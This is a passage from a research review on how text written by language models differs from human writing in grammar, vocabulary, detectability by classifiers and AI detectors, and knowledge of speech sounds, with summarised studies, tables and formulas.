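| Syntactic constructions | 3.342 | 3.221 to 3.284 |
| Lexical types | 4.727 | 4.700 to 4.877 |

These values are easier to interpret when converted to the number of equally common types that would produce them. Assuming natural logarithms, people used the equivalent of 28 constructions and the models 25 to 27. For lexical types, people used the equivalent of 113 and the models 110 to 131, with only Falcon below the human figure. The differences are statistically reliable but modest, with the models less diverse than people in constructions but mostly more diverse in lexical types.

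Zamaraeva and colleagues also compared the grammar of 12 individual journalists. The journalists differed more from one another than from a model, so in this respect a model resembles an average writer. The models were all very similar to one another.

In samples of 25,000 sentences, people used 1,736 participial clauses and the models averaged 1,116, which seems to contradict Reinhart and colleagues. This is probably because these were base models, and Reinhart and colleagues found that only instruction-tuned models used more participial clauses than people. The counts of individual constructions are weaker evidence than the overall diversity scores, because none of the frequency differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

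### Newer models and grammatical variety

Several of the same researchers repeated the experiment with newer, instruction-tuned models in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos et al.). They tested Llama 3.3, Mistral 7B v0.3, GPT-4o and three sizes of Qwen 2.5, and compared the models' output with *New York Times* paragraphs from 2025 and with the earlier texts. The journalists' writing had hardly changed. The newer models used a narrower range of syntactic constructions than the older ones, and their range of lexical types shrank even more. Participial clauses such as "killing all on board" were now typical of the models, which supports the explanation that tuning introduces them.

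The drop in "lexical diversity" concerns lexical types, which are grammatical categories such as common noun or transitive verb, not distinct words. A text made up mostly of different common nouns and transitive verbs would have a varied vocabulary but few lexical types. The drop can therefore be consistent with newer models' high vocabulary scores.

Sentence length changed as well:

| Text | Average sentence length (tokens) | Sentences of up to 15 tokens | Fragments |
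|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, both periods | 22 | 32–33% | 12–13% |
| Older base models | 18–19 | 35–39% | 10–13% |
| Newer instruction-tuned models | 26–30 | 1–4% | 2% |

The newer models wrote longer sentences, but analysing them with the grammar took less time and memory than analysing human sentences of the same length. They also used a narrower range of punctuation, and GPT-4o wrote few quotations, em dashes or semicolons. Gude and colleagues suggest that the newer models leave out names, dates and figures to avoid making false statements, and that this caution affects their grammar.

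Instruction tuning may not be the only cause. The older models continued a text, whereas the newer ones were told to act as a professional journalist and write one paragraph of several sentences. That instruction alone could remove most fragments. The two groups also differ in size and training data, so a test that isolates tuning would compare the base and tuned versions of one model on the same paragraphs.

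Newer studies suggest that each model's answers are becoming more distinctive. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, gave 18 models the same open-ended questions and compared the answers on 25 measures. For five model families, they also compared releases from 2024 to 2026. Over that period, answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, and answers from different models became less alike on 14 of 21.

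Different models were more alike in grammar than in how they began an answer. The distance between answers in their mix of parts of speech was 0.016 within one model, 0.034 between two models and 0.077 for randomly paired answers. For opening lines, the distances were 0.068, 0.324 and 0.357, so two models' answers to the same question began almost as differently as randomly paired answers.

### Constructions in 2026 models

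Most grammatical studies cover models from 2025 or earlier. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, examined newer ones, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6, in chats, coding sessions and essays. They chose features that research on reading has linked to difficulty, such as:

- verbs that normally need a living subject with a lifeless one, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail"
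- verbs made from nouns, as in "calendar it"
- three or more nouns in a row, as in "horror movie soundtrack generator"
- relative clauses without "that", as in "a first name he'd never hear anyone use"

All nine of the most advanced models used more inanimate subjects of this kind and more rare word sequences than people did. In conversation, most also stacked more nouns and left out "that" more often. The human conversation samples were film and television subtitles, which are a poor match for someone consulting a chatbot. The comparison with student essays is fairer because the students answered the same questions as the models. The clearest differences in that comparison were the inanimate subjects and rare word sequences.

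Clark and colleagues also checked whether the subject matter required these constructions. They machine-translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but changes the wording. Many of the difficult features became less common, so plainer wording was available. Translation programs tend to make any text more ordinary, which could have caused the drop. But text from the Llama models and the Olmo base model changed little on several of these features, so this tendency is unlikely to be the only cause.

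The style is not getting steadily denser. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons, although the difference was clear in only eight. Clark and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code favours compressed language.

### Parser errors, prompts and genres

All these counts depend on software that can mislabel words. In GPT-4o's sentence about the fighters, a program could label "Show" or "blows" as a verb. Random errors would matter little in a large corpus, but errors that are more common in human text could create false differences. Real conversation is probably harder to label than a model's neat dialogue, so some of the large gap in that register may come from the software. Nieth and colleagues relabelled the recorded conversations with the program they used for everything else, because a different one would have introduced a bias.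 This made the labelling consistent, but some labels may still be wrong.

The English Resource Grammar failed to analyze 5% to 7% of the journalists' sentences but only 1.5% to 4% of the models' sentences. The counts exclude these sentences. If the excluded sentences contain unusual constructions, the true gap in grammatical variety between people and models is wider than the published one.

Changing the wording of a prompt matters less than changing the role it gives the model. Nieth and colleagues wrote four alternative versions of their conversation prompt, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. Milička and colleagues replaced a short instruction to continue the text with the long system prompt that ChatGPT used in 2023. With the long prompt, the style of GPT-3.5 was closer to that of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o than to its own style with the short prompt. Studies that use a bare prompt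 may therefore not describe the text that chatbot users see.

Both studies that use the English Resource Grammar focus on news, and all of this work covers only English and Czech. Most of the genres are also ones people wrote in before chatbots existed. An assistant's answer to a question, probably the most common kind of model text, has no obvious human counterpart.

### Fine-tuning on a genre

If instruction tuning creates the style, further training on human texts might remove it. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) tested this with tweets in *When Detection Fails*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on up to 2,000 tweets, then compared the output of the fine-tuned and ordinary models with 11,000 tweets by people on 11 controversial topics. The scores below run from −1 to 1, where zero means no difference and positive values mean the feature was more common in the model's tweets.

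| Feature | Ordinary GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Length | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Contractions | 0.39 | −0.02 |
| Adverbs | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Nominalisations | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Hashtags | 0.26 | −0.29 |
| Capital letters | −0.15 | −0.18 |

Fine-tuning removed nearly all the grammatical differences, though the output went from having too many hashtags to too few, and its use of capitals remained almost unchanged. Fine-tuning worked far better than the examples that Nieth and colleagues put in their prompts. Training on a few thousand short texts can therefore change an instruction-tuned model's default style, at least for tweets.

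Human grammar is easy to imitate in tweets, because they have little room for participial clauses or long noun phrases. Even without fine-tuning, GPT-4o used only slightly more nominalisations than people did, whereas the rate was twice the human rate in the longer texts that Reinhart and colleagues studied. It is still unclear whether fine-tuning would work as well for news reports or short stories, where the grammatical differences are larger.

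## Identifying authors from linguistic features

If people and models differ consistently in vocabulary and grammar, a classifier (a program that sorts texts into groups) should be able to tell who wrote a text by counting those features. The best-known examples are commercial AI detectors, but linguists also use classifiers to study how groups of texts differ. If a classifier uses only interpretable features, such as the rate of nominalisations, and correctly sorts texts it was not trained on, some of those features must differ reliably between the groups.

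Kendro and colleagues' classifier passed this test using four measures of vocabulary, but only for one essay question and four models from one company. Larger studies have covered other genres, models and languages.

### Training, testing and ablation

Training starts with texts of known origin. A program turns each text into a list of numbers, one per feature, standardised in the same way as for Biber's dimensions. A linear classifier then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

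score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Here z is the text's standardised value for a feature, w is that feature's weight and b is a constant. The classifier labels a text "model" if the score is positive and "human" if it is negative. Suppose b is 0, nominalisations have a weight of 0.8 and contractions have a weight of −0.5. A text one standard deviation above average in nominalisations and two above average in contractions scores 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, so the classifier labels it human. Training finds the weights that best separate the two groups.

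When a classifier uses hundreds of features, some of its weights will fit chance patterns in the training texts. Researchers therefore hold back some of the texts and test the classifier only on those. A stricter test holds back all the texts from one genre or one family of models.

Plain accuracy can mislead when one group is much larger. If 97% of the texts come from models, a program that labels everything "model" is 97% accurate. Many studies therefore report an F1 score for each group:

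F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision (P) is the share of texts given a group's label that belong to that group, and recall (R) is the share of the group's texts that received the label. Macro F1 is the average of the groups' F1 scores. With two groups of equal size, random guessing gives about 50%.

Researchers use ablation to find out which features matter. They remove one group of features, retrain the classifier and measure how far its score falls. A large drop means that the group contained information the other features lacked. A small drop is harder to interpret, because the remaining features may contain the same information. For instance, removing the number of syllables would barely lower the score if the classifier still had the number of words.

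### Lexical richness in new genres and models

El Attar and colleagues used ablation on linear classifiers with 284 features in 11 areas. The models in their collection had continued human texts from the first 30 words. The table shows the change in macro F1, in percentage points, when the researchers removed one area. The full set of features scored 83.2% in the first test, where the genres and models also appeared in the training texts. It scored 81.1% in the second, where both the genres (news, dialogues, film reviews and medical texts) and the models (GPT-4 and GPT-5.6-sol) were new.

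| Area removed | Features | Example | Familiar texts | New genres and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical richness | 3 | Type-token ratio (TTR) | −14.3 | −23.6 |
| Information | 2 | How far the text can be compressed | −1.5 | +1.7 |
| Parts of speech | 18 | Share of nouns | −1.1 | −1.2 |
| Surface | 6 | Number of words | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| Psycholinguistic | 77 | How concrete the words are | −0.3 | +2.3 |
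| Dependencies | 47 | Grammatical links between words | −0.2 | +1.3 |
| Emotion | 36 | Words associated with anger | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| Morphology | 58 | Tense and number | −0.1 | +2.9 |
| Semantic | 16 | Hedges such as "perhaps" | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Readability | 2 | Flesch reading ease | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Named entities | 19 | Names of people and places | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The lexical richness features are TTR, lexical density and a count of words that occur only once in the whole set of texts. On the new genres and models, a classifier with only these three features scored 89.4%, more than the one with all 284. The larger classifier had apparently used the other features to learn patterns in the training texts that did not recur elsewhere. Lexical richness also improved scores by 3 to 18 points whenever the researchers held back a single model family, and by 2 to 28 points whenever they held back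 a single genre.

It was less useful within some model families. When the researchers trained and tested the classifier on OpenAI models alone, removing it made almost no difference. The full classifier also did poorly on some kinds of text despite its good overall scores. For GPT-5.6-sol, the newest model in the study, the classifier scored 99.3% on news but 44.3% on dialogues.

Lexical richness may be a strong feature partly because it depends on text length. The study used plain TTR and left out the other diversity measures as theoretically equivalent, although MATTR and HD-D handle length very differently. In one example, a 978-token human news article has a TTR of 0.28, while LLaMA-13B's 160-token continuation of the same opening has a TTR of 0.68. A gap in that direction would appear even if both writers had the same vocabulary, because TTR falls as texts get longer. The classifier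 also had the word count, so lexical richness must have added some information to it. But TTR falls nonlinearly with length, and a linear classifier can't reconstruct that curve from the word count, so length may still account for part of the signal.

### A feature with the same average in both groups

TTR also ranked first in a study with different features and a different kind of classifier. Rallapalli, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Stylistic Variation in Human and LLM Writing*, analysed 467,985 texts from RAID, a collection that developers use to test AI detectors. It covers eight genres and 11 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They counted Biber's features and trained a random forest, which combines the results of 200 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on a text.

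They shuffled the values of one feature among the texts, instead of removing the feature, and measured how much performance dropped. TTR mattered most, even though the models' vocabulary was on average about as varied as that of humans. Human texts had TTRs in a narrow band around the mean, whereas the models' values were more spread out. A decision tree can test whether a value lies outside the band, which a linear classifier can't do.

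The way the texts were generated may explain the spread in TTR. Some RAID texts were generated by always choosing the most probable token, and others with settings that penalise repetition. These methods would push TTR in opposite directions and leave the average almost unchanged. The prompts also did not set a length, so differences in text length could have widened the spread.

The same experiment shows that a classifier's F1 can depend heavily on the threshold it uses to label texts. Trained on the full collection, in which only about 3% of the texts are human, the forest had an F1 of 0.21 for human texts. With four model texts for each human one, its F1 rose to 0.67. Yet both versions ranked texts almost equally well. Given a random human text and a random model text, either version would give the model text the higher "model" score about 98% of the time.

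Genre influenced style more than authorship did. A model's news reports resembled human news reports more than the same model's poems. A classifier trained on human news and model-written poetry could therefore score very well by distinguishing poetry from news. Within genres, human texts often grouped with those of base models, while chat models' texts tended to form their own groups, as Reinhart and colleagues also found.

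### Hindi and other languages

*TRIDENT AND SHAKTI* (Agrahari, Kumar and Singh, 2026) compared 83,900 Hindi texts by people with texts by eight models. The average type-token ratio (TTR) was 0.84 for people and between 0.40 and 0.60 for the models. But TTR tends to fall as texts get longer, and the human texts averaged 29 words while the models' averaged between 115 and 773, so the difference is almost no evidence that people use a more varied vocabulary.

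The share of very common words, such as the Hindi equivalents of "of" and "and", depends less on text length. It was 20% in the human texts and 9% to 17% in the models' texts, which would fit the dense, noun-heavy style that other studies found in English. But the figures are inconsistent. For ChatGPT, the study reports an average of 89 such words in texts of 148 words, which would be 60%, but gives the share as 14%.

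The study's own detection method measures how much a text changes when a language model translates it into another language and back, rather than counting linguistic features. Text by GPT changed less than text by people. Agrahari and colleagues suggest that translation pulls every text towards the model's usual style, so a text already in that style changes less. They also tested the method in Urdu, Arabic, Russian, Chinese, English and Korean, where it showed promise, although the results varied with the language and the translation model. AI-generated text therefore seems to be closer to models' usual wording in several languages, but the evidence for particular features of vocabulary still comes mostly from English.

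### Telling one model from another

Linguists have long identified human authors by their use of common words. In Scientific American's *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style*, Karolina Rudnicka applied one such method, Burrows's Delta, to short texts about diabetes. A sample of ChatGPT's texts had a distance of 0.92 from all of ChatGPT's texts and 1.49 from Gemini's. The first distance is somewhat too small because the sample was part of the ChatGPT collection it was compared with. The difference in word choice is still plain. ChatGPT tended to use "glucose" and Gemini "sugar", and "high blood sugar" occurred 158 times in Gemini's texts and 25 times in ChatGPT's.

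Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, tested this on a larger scale. They gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, trained a neural network on 10,000 answers from each to identify which model wrote an answer, and tested it on 1,000 more. It was right 97.1% of the time. To find out which features distinguished the models, the researchers altered the texts and retrained the network. They did the same with four base models.

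| Version of the text | Five chat models | Four base models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 87.3% |
| Without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% | 75.4% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.9% |
| Formatting only | 73.1% | 38.5% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| Summarised | 58.1% | 44.7% |
| Random guessing | 20% | 25% |

Word choice alone is enough to identify the model behind most chat texts, even after shuffling the words has destroyed the grammar. The models differ even in how often they use very common words, with Claude using "the" and "and" less than the others did. Translating the texts replaces every word but hardly lowers the accuracy, so the models must also differ in what they include and how they arrange it. Interpretable features therefore capture only part of what makes a model recognisable.

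Sampling settings were much harder to identify. The classifier distinguished five temperatures of one model with 37.9% accuracy, against 20% for guessing. Models from one family were also harder to separate, with 59.8% accuracy for four sizes of Qwen 2.5. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found the same pattern with a simpler classifier, which identified the model family 80.4% of the time but the exact model only 49.6% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from subject matter, since the Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions when left to choose a topic.

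Sun and colleagues showed that shared training data can make models alike. After they trained the base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing gives 50%. When they trained one copy of a Qwen base model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, the classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that fine-tuning changes a model's characteristic word and grammar frequencies.

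In another test, Sun and colleagues left one model at a time out of the training data and recorded which of the other models the classifier attributed its answers to. The classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, which was also its most common choice for Claude's and Gemini's answers. It attributed 76.0% of DeepSeek's answers to Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on large amounts of model-written text.

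This is weaker evidence about the companies' data. The classifier had to pick one of five labels, so ChatGPT may just have been the closest available match for Grok. Two companies could also develop similar styles independently if their raters preferred the same kind of answer. Classification can show that two models write alike, but explaining why requires access to the training data or an experiment that changes it.

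### Differences that readers may miss

A classifier can also rely on differences too small for a reader to notice, such as a slightly lower rate of "the". Abbas (2025), in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, gave two automatic judges the opening of a text and two continuations, one by the original author and one by a model. The first judge compared numerical representations of style, and the second was GPT-4o, which simply read the texts and chose. When GPT-4o had also written the false continuation, the results were:

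| Genre | Style comparison | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 70% | 96% |
| Transcribed speech | 100% | 33% |

In transcribed speech, one method identified the human continuation every time, while the other picked the wrong one in two cases out of three. One method can therefore detect a difference that another misses, and neither is a substitute for asking people.

Agrahari and colleagues asked four native speakers of Hindi to judge whether 800 texts were written by a person or a model. The judges' agreement was only moderate, at 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed more about fluency, at 0.72. These figures don't measure how often the judges were right or which features they noticed.

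### Why detectors misclassify non-native writers

Many detectors use perplexity, the measure of how hard a text is to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ))

N is the number of tokens and p(wᵢ) is the probability the model assigned to token wᵢ. If every token had a probability of 0.44, the perplexity would be 2.3, and if every token had a probability of 0.08, it would be 12.5. Model text tends to have low perplexity because models usually generate probable words. But people with a limited vocabulary also use common words in common combinations, so a detector that relies on perplexity can misclassify their writing as a model's.

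In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese website and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors were almost always right about the American essays but labelled 61.2% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. Those 18 had lower perplexity than the rest.

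The two groups wrote on different topics, so language proficiency may not explain the whole gap. Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), describes a further experiment in which researchers had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of the American essays while keeping the topics the same. The simplified essays had lower perplexity, and the detectors misclassified more of them.

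Newer evidence shows that the problem persists in some detectors, but that plain vocabulary is only part of the cause. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on texts by non-native speakers, before and after professional editing. One author works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the texts. The table gives the share of texts from 2018 to 2022, before chatbots were widely used, that each of four detectors wrongly labelled as AI-generated.

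| Detector | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Editing reduced the errors of MAGE, which was trained on labelled examples, but not those of Fast-DetectGPT, which uses word probabilities. This suggests that non-native wording was not the only cause of the errors. Mistakes are hard for a language model to predict, so correcting them can make a text look more like a model's. Texts whose TTR rose during editing tended to get lower AI scores, but the correlations were only about −0.07.

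The extreme error rates partly reflect the design of the test. Park and colleagues converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and used a cut-off of 0.5 for every detector, which may be wrong for some of them. They also had no comparison group of native speakers, so the study can't show how much worse non-native writers fare.

Commercial detectors seem to do better on unassisted writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram rarely labelled essays from before ChatGPT as AI-written, although errors were more common when "mixed" labels also counted as AI. It did not report separate figures for non-native writers. In an assessment of its own detector, Turnitin reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

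Many non-native writers now use AI to translate or correct their own work, and detectors can flag the result. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested published abstracts that AI had lightly edited. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. AI had in fact edited these texts, but a teacher who takes a flag to mean that AI wrote the text could accuse a student who only used it to correct their English.

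## Experiments on speech sounds in language models

A text-only model can often tell whether two words rhyme, or whether an invented word sounds like English, even though writing does not show how words sound. Psychologists and computer scientists study this ability with tasks from research on human speech. Most of these tasks involve judging single words, so they reveal little about which sounds are common in the text models write.

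### How text carries information about sound

A model learning to predict the next token can learn about pronunciation indirectly from several sources, including spelling. Letters and sounds correspond almost one to one in Spanish, which has a shallow orthography, but less closely in English, which has a deep one. *Examining Chat GPT with nonwords and machine psycholinguistic techniques* (Vitevitch, 2025) gives the example of the sound /f/, which is spelled differently in "fig", "phone", "cuff" and "cough". The "gh" of "cough" is silent in "dough" and stands for a hard "g" in "ghost". English spelling still has many regularities that a model can learn. Text also contains explicit information about sound, such as the pronunciations in dictionaries and the rhymes in poems.

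Tokenisation makes the task harder. A model usually receives a common word like "night" as a single token, without its letters. The tokens for "night" and "kite" don't show that the words rhyme, so the model has to learn this from the contexts in which they occur.

### The consonant bias in people

The consonants of "natural" (n, t, r, l) fit few English words besides "neutral", while its vowels (a, u, a) also fit "casual", "manual" and "factual". People rely more on consonants than on vowels to identify words, a tendency psychologists call the consonant bias.

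*Emergence of a phonological bias in ChatGPT* (Toro, 2023) describes two kinds of evidence that people rely more on consonants than on vowels to recognize words. In word reconstruction, listeners hear a nonword such as "kebra" and change one sound to make a real word. They tend to change the vowel to make "cobra" rather than the consonant to make "zebra". In masked priming, a string of letters appears very briefly before a word. A string with the word's consonants speeds up recognition as much as the word itself does, but a string with its vowels has no reliable effect.

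Researchers disagree about what causes the consonant bias. One acoustic explanation is that listeners sort consonants into sharper categories than vowels. Another explanation is that consonants carry more information. They outnumber vowels in all 563 languages of a survey that Toro cites, so they distinguish more words. A consonant bias in a text-only model would show that the bias can develop without sound.

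The human bias also has exceptions. Rodríguez-Moreno, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Phonotactic structure modulates the role of consonants and vowels in lexical processing*, cite studies of Cantonese and Mandarin that found no consonant advantage, and studies of infants that found a vowel bias. In their own experiment, 77 Spanish-speaking students learned invented names for unfamiliar objects. Some names differed from each other only in a consonant ("sar" and "tar") and others only in a vowel ("jis" and "jos"). The reported odds work out at these typical accuracies:

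| Names | Differing in a consonant | Differing in a vowel |
|---|---|---|
| One syllable | 91% | 94% |
| Two syllables | 91% | 87% |

Vowels last longer in one-syllable Spanish words, which may make the vowels easier to tell apart. The consonant bias can therefore depend on word length, even within one language.

### Toro's experiment with ChatGPT

Toro chose 100 English words of two to four syllables and made two nonwords from each, one with a changed consonant but the same vowels ("nalural" for "natural") and one with a changed vowel but the same consonants ("nateral"). Both changes were in the same syllable, which was almost never the first. Toro then asked ChatGPT which nonword was more similar to the original word. Toro repeated the experiment with 100 Spanish words and a Spanish prompt.

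The peer-reviewed version, *ChatGPT Relies More Heavily on Consonants Than on Vowels to Recognize Words* (Toro, 2026), repeats the experiment on a larger scale. Toro paid 22 people, who did not know the hypothesis, to create ChatGPT accounts, enter each prompt in a new chat and record the answers. ChatGPT answered questions about all 200 words on each account in June and July 2024.

| | 2023 draft | 2026 paper |
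|---|---|---|
| Model | ChatGPT, version not given | GPT-4o, default settings |
| Runs | One | 22 accounts |
| Consonants preserved, English | 76% | 76.1% |
| Consonants preserved, Spanish | 74% | 72.2% |
| Main claim | ChatGPT has a phonological bias | Its answers resemble the human consonant bias |

Random choices would preserve the consonants 50% of the time. Neither the length of the word nor the position of the changed syllable made a significant difference.

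The 22 accounts are repeated samples from one model, so they are not comparable to 22 human participants. In English their scores had a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points, compared with the 4.3 points expected by chance if every answer had an independent 76% chance of preserving the consonants. The accounts therefore show the result is repeatable but add little evidence about other models or words.

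The English score was slightly higher than the Spanish one, but the difference was not statistically significant and may be due to chance. Toro attributes it to GPT-3's training data, about 93% of which was English and at most 0.8% Spanish.

### Other explanations for the result

To test whether consonant changes had simply produced stranger spellings, Toro compared the frequencies of bigrams, or pairs of adjacent letters. Changing "natural" to "nalural", for example, replaces "at" and "tu" with "al" and "lu". On average, bigram frequency did not differ significantly between the real words, the nonwords with a changed consonant and those with a changed vowel.

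This control rules out a simple difference in letter pairs, but spelling could still matter in other ways. Bigram frequency does not reflect where in a word a pair appears. For "father", the nonwords were "fatheg" and "fathor". The pair "eg" is common inside English words, but few words end in it, whereas "-or" is a familiar ending, as in "author". People also often misspell unstressed vowels, as in "seperate", so a model's training text may contain many words with one wrong vowel.

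Some of the English vowel changes barely affect pronunciation. Unlike "elegart", "elegunt" sounds almost the same as "elegant". ChatGPT could have chosen the nonword that sounded closer, without treating consonants as special. This explanation works less well for Spanish, where unstressed vowels remain distinct. "Cabillo" clearly differs from "caballo" ("horse"), yet ChatGPT still preserved the consonants in 72.2% of its Spanish choices.

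The draft's list of nonwords also has a few flaws. "Aced", made from "acid", is a real word. "Writu", made from "write", turns a silent letter into an extra syllable. These cases are too few to explain the overall result, but they show that the experiment changed letters, which do not always correspond to sounds.

Tokenisation is another possible cause. If GPT-4o splits a nonword into fragments that also occur in similar real words, it may treat the nonword as close to those words for reasons unrelated to consonants and vowels. Toro acknowledges that the preference could come from tokenisation, statistics of word fragments or regularities of spelling, and leaves the question open.

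The comparison with people is also indirect. No human group did the same task, so it is unknown how often people would preserve the consonants in these choices. Masked priming measures how fast people recognise a word, while Toro asked ChatGPT for a considered judgement. Toro notes this difference and suggests measuring the model's internal activity or an equivalent of reaction time.

The experiment shows that GPT-4o usually judges a nonword with the original consonants to be the closer match, but not that the model represents consonants as sounds or favours any sounds when it writes. A useful next test would use one-syllable Spanish nonwords, for which Rodríguez-Moreno and colleagues found a vowel bias in people. If that bias comes from the length of spoken vowels, a text-only model should not show it.

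### Other judgements about nonwords

In the summer of 2024, Vitevitch gave GPT-4o four tasks with nonwords to compare its performance with people's, without assuming that the two work the same way.

In one task, GPT-4o had to define 52 English words that have fallen out of use, such as "upknocking", the job of waking people in the morning. It defined 36 correctly, responded that it did not recognise 11 and gave wrong definitions for five. It defined "flothery", which means slovenly but trying to look fine, as light and fluffy, probably because the word resembles "froth" and "fluff". This task mostly tests memory for meanings, but the error suggests that GPT-4o guesses the meaning of an unfamiliar word from its form.

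Another task came closer to testing sound. Vitevitch gave GPT-4o 20 Spanish words and asked for a word that sounded like each one. After three answers in English, it switched to Spanish. In this round, 17 of the 20 answers differed from the original word by one speech sound, as "peso" does from "beso". Spanish spelling is so regular that changing one letter usually produces such an answer.

Vitevitch then asked specifically for English words. Four answers sounded identical to the Spanish word, nine differed by one sound and seven by more. These answers are less accurate but better evidence of knowledge about sound, because GPT-4o matched words that are close in pronunciation but not in spelling, such as "mina" with "meaner" and "liga" with "league".

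In a third task, GPT-4o rated how much 60 one-syllable nonwords sounded like English words, on a scale from 1 to 7. Nineteen native speakers had heard and rated the same nonwords in an earlier study. Vitevitch compared the ratings with phonotactic probability, a measure of how common a word's sounds and sound sequences are in English. The correlation with the probability of individual sounds was 0.55 for people and 0.35 for GPT-4o. When the raters judged how likely they would be to buy a product named after the nonword, the correlation was 0.51 for both.

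GPT-4o therefore prefers common English sound patterns, as people do, although less strongly when it judges resemblance to English. The abstract also states that GPT-4o's ratings correlated with human ones, but the results section reports no correlation between the two. The paper gives a p-value below 0.0001 for a correlation of 0.35, but with only 60 nonwords the p-value is about 0.006, which is still significant.

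### Information about sound inside the network

A model may contain information about pronunciation that its answers do not reveal. Researchers look for it with probes, which are simple programs trained to predict a property of a word from the numbers inside the model. If a probe succeeds on new words, the model must contain information related to that property.

Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, trained probes on six models, from the small BERT to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. One probe distinguished rhyming word pairs from other pairs. They used only rhymes whose last three letters differed, such as "night" and "kite", so that the probe could not identify rhymes by matching the spelling of those endings. Other probes predicted a word's pronunciation and its number of syllables.

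Information about sound was usually strongest in the middle layers, between 20% and 60% of the way through the network. For Llama 3.1, the rhyme probe was right 79.8% of the time at a depth of 20% and 74.9% of the time at the final layer, compared with 50% for guessing. Tests that rely only on a model's answers may therefore underestimate what it has learned about sound.

Liao and Shi then put slashes between letters, so that "boy" became "b/o/y" and the model had to read each letter separately. The rhyme probe's best accuracy rose from 79.8% to 85.1% for Llama 3.1 and from 66.2% to 79.1% for the older GPT-2. Ordinary tokens thus seem to obscure information in the spelling. But adding slashes did not consistently improve the models' own answers about rhyme, so a model can have the information inside its network without using it.

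Tokens can also cut across syllables. Liao and Shi measure this with the syllabification-tokenization alignment distance (STAD):

STAD = Σ |b(i) − c(i)| / n

Here n is the number of places where a word could be split, b(i) is 1 if the tokeniser splits it at place i and 0 if not, and c(i) is 1 if there is a syllable boundary at place i and 0 if not. "Musical" has seven letters, so it could be split at six places. Its syllables are "mu", "si" and "cal". If a tokeniser splits it into "mus" and "ical", the two divisions disagree at three of the six places, which gives a STAD of 0.5.

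The table shows the result of each Llama 3.1 probe at the layer where it did best. R² is the share of the variation that the probe predicts, and a perfect score is 1.

| Task | Tokens match syllables | STAD above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of syllables | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Pronunciation | 0.39 | 0.35 |

The difference in syllable counting may arise because, when tokens match syllables exactly, a probe could succeed by detecting how many tokens a word has. The number of tokens does not reveal a word's pronunciation, and the difference for pronunciation is much smaller. Words with a high STAD also tend to have more related words in other languages, as "music" does, which could make them harder for other reasons. Liao and Shi acknowledge that most of their evidence is correlational.

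They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on 4,200 examples, many of which included pronunciations in the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA). Its answers improved on all three tasks, while its scores on two general benchmarks fell by about one percentage point. An existing model can therefore learn to make better use of information about sound without a new tokeniser.

### Knowing a pronunciation and using it

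English spelling gives many clues to pronunciation, so a model may answer correctly without knowing much about sound. Chinese characters give fewer clues, so Yue, Shen and Lu (2026) tested models in Chinese in *Phun-Bench*. They first asked for the pinyin (the pronunciation written in the Latin alphabet) of 5,345 characters. The models generally did better than people.

Language models did worse when they had to use this knowledge. Yue and colleagues took common four-character Chinese idioms and replaced the characters with others pronounced the same way. The result is nonsense on the page, but a Chinese speaker who reads it aloud hears the idiom. People recovered nearly all the idioms, while GPT-4o recovered 61.8%.

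GPT-4o did far better when the task was split into two steps. It converted 99.6% of the nonsense strings into pinyin and identified the idiom from the pinyin 94.6% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 94.2%. GPT-4o could therefore do both steps, but it often failed to get from the nonsense string to the idiom directly. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that can write out such steps before it answers, recovered 97.7% of the idioms.

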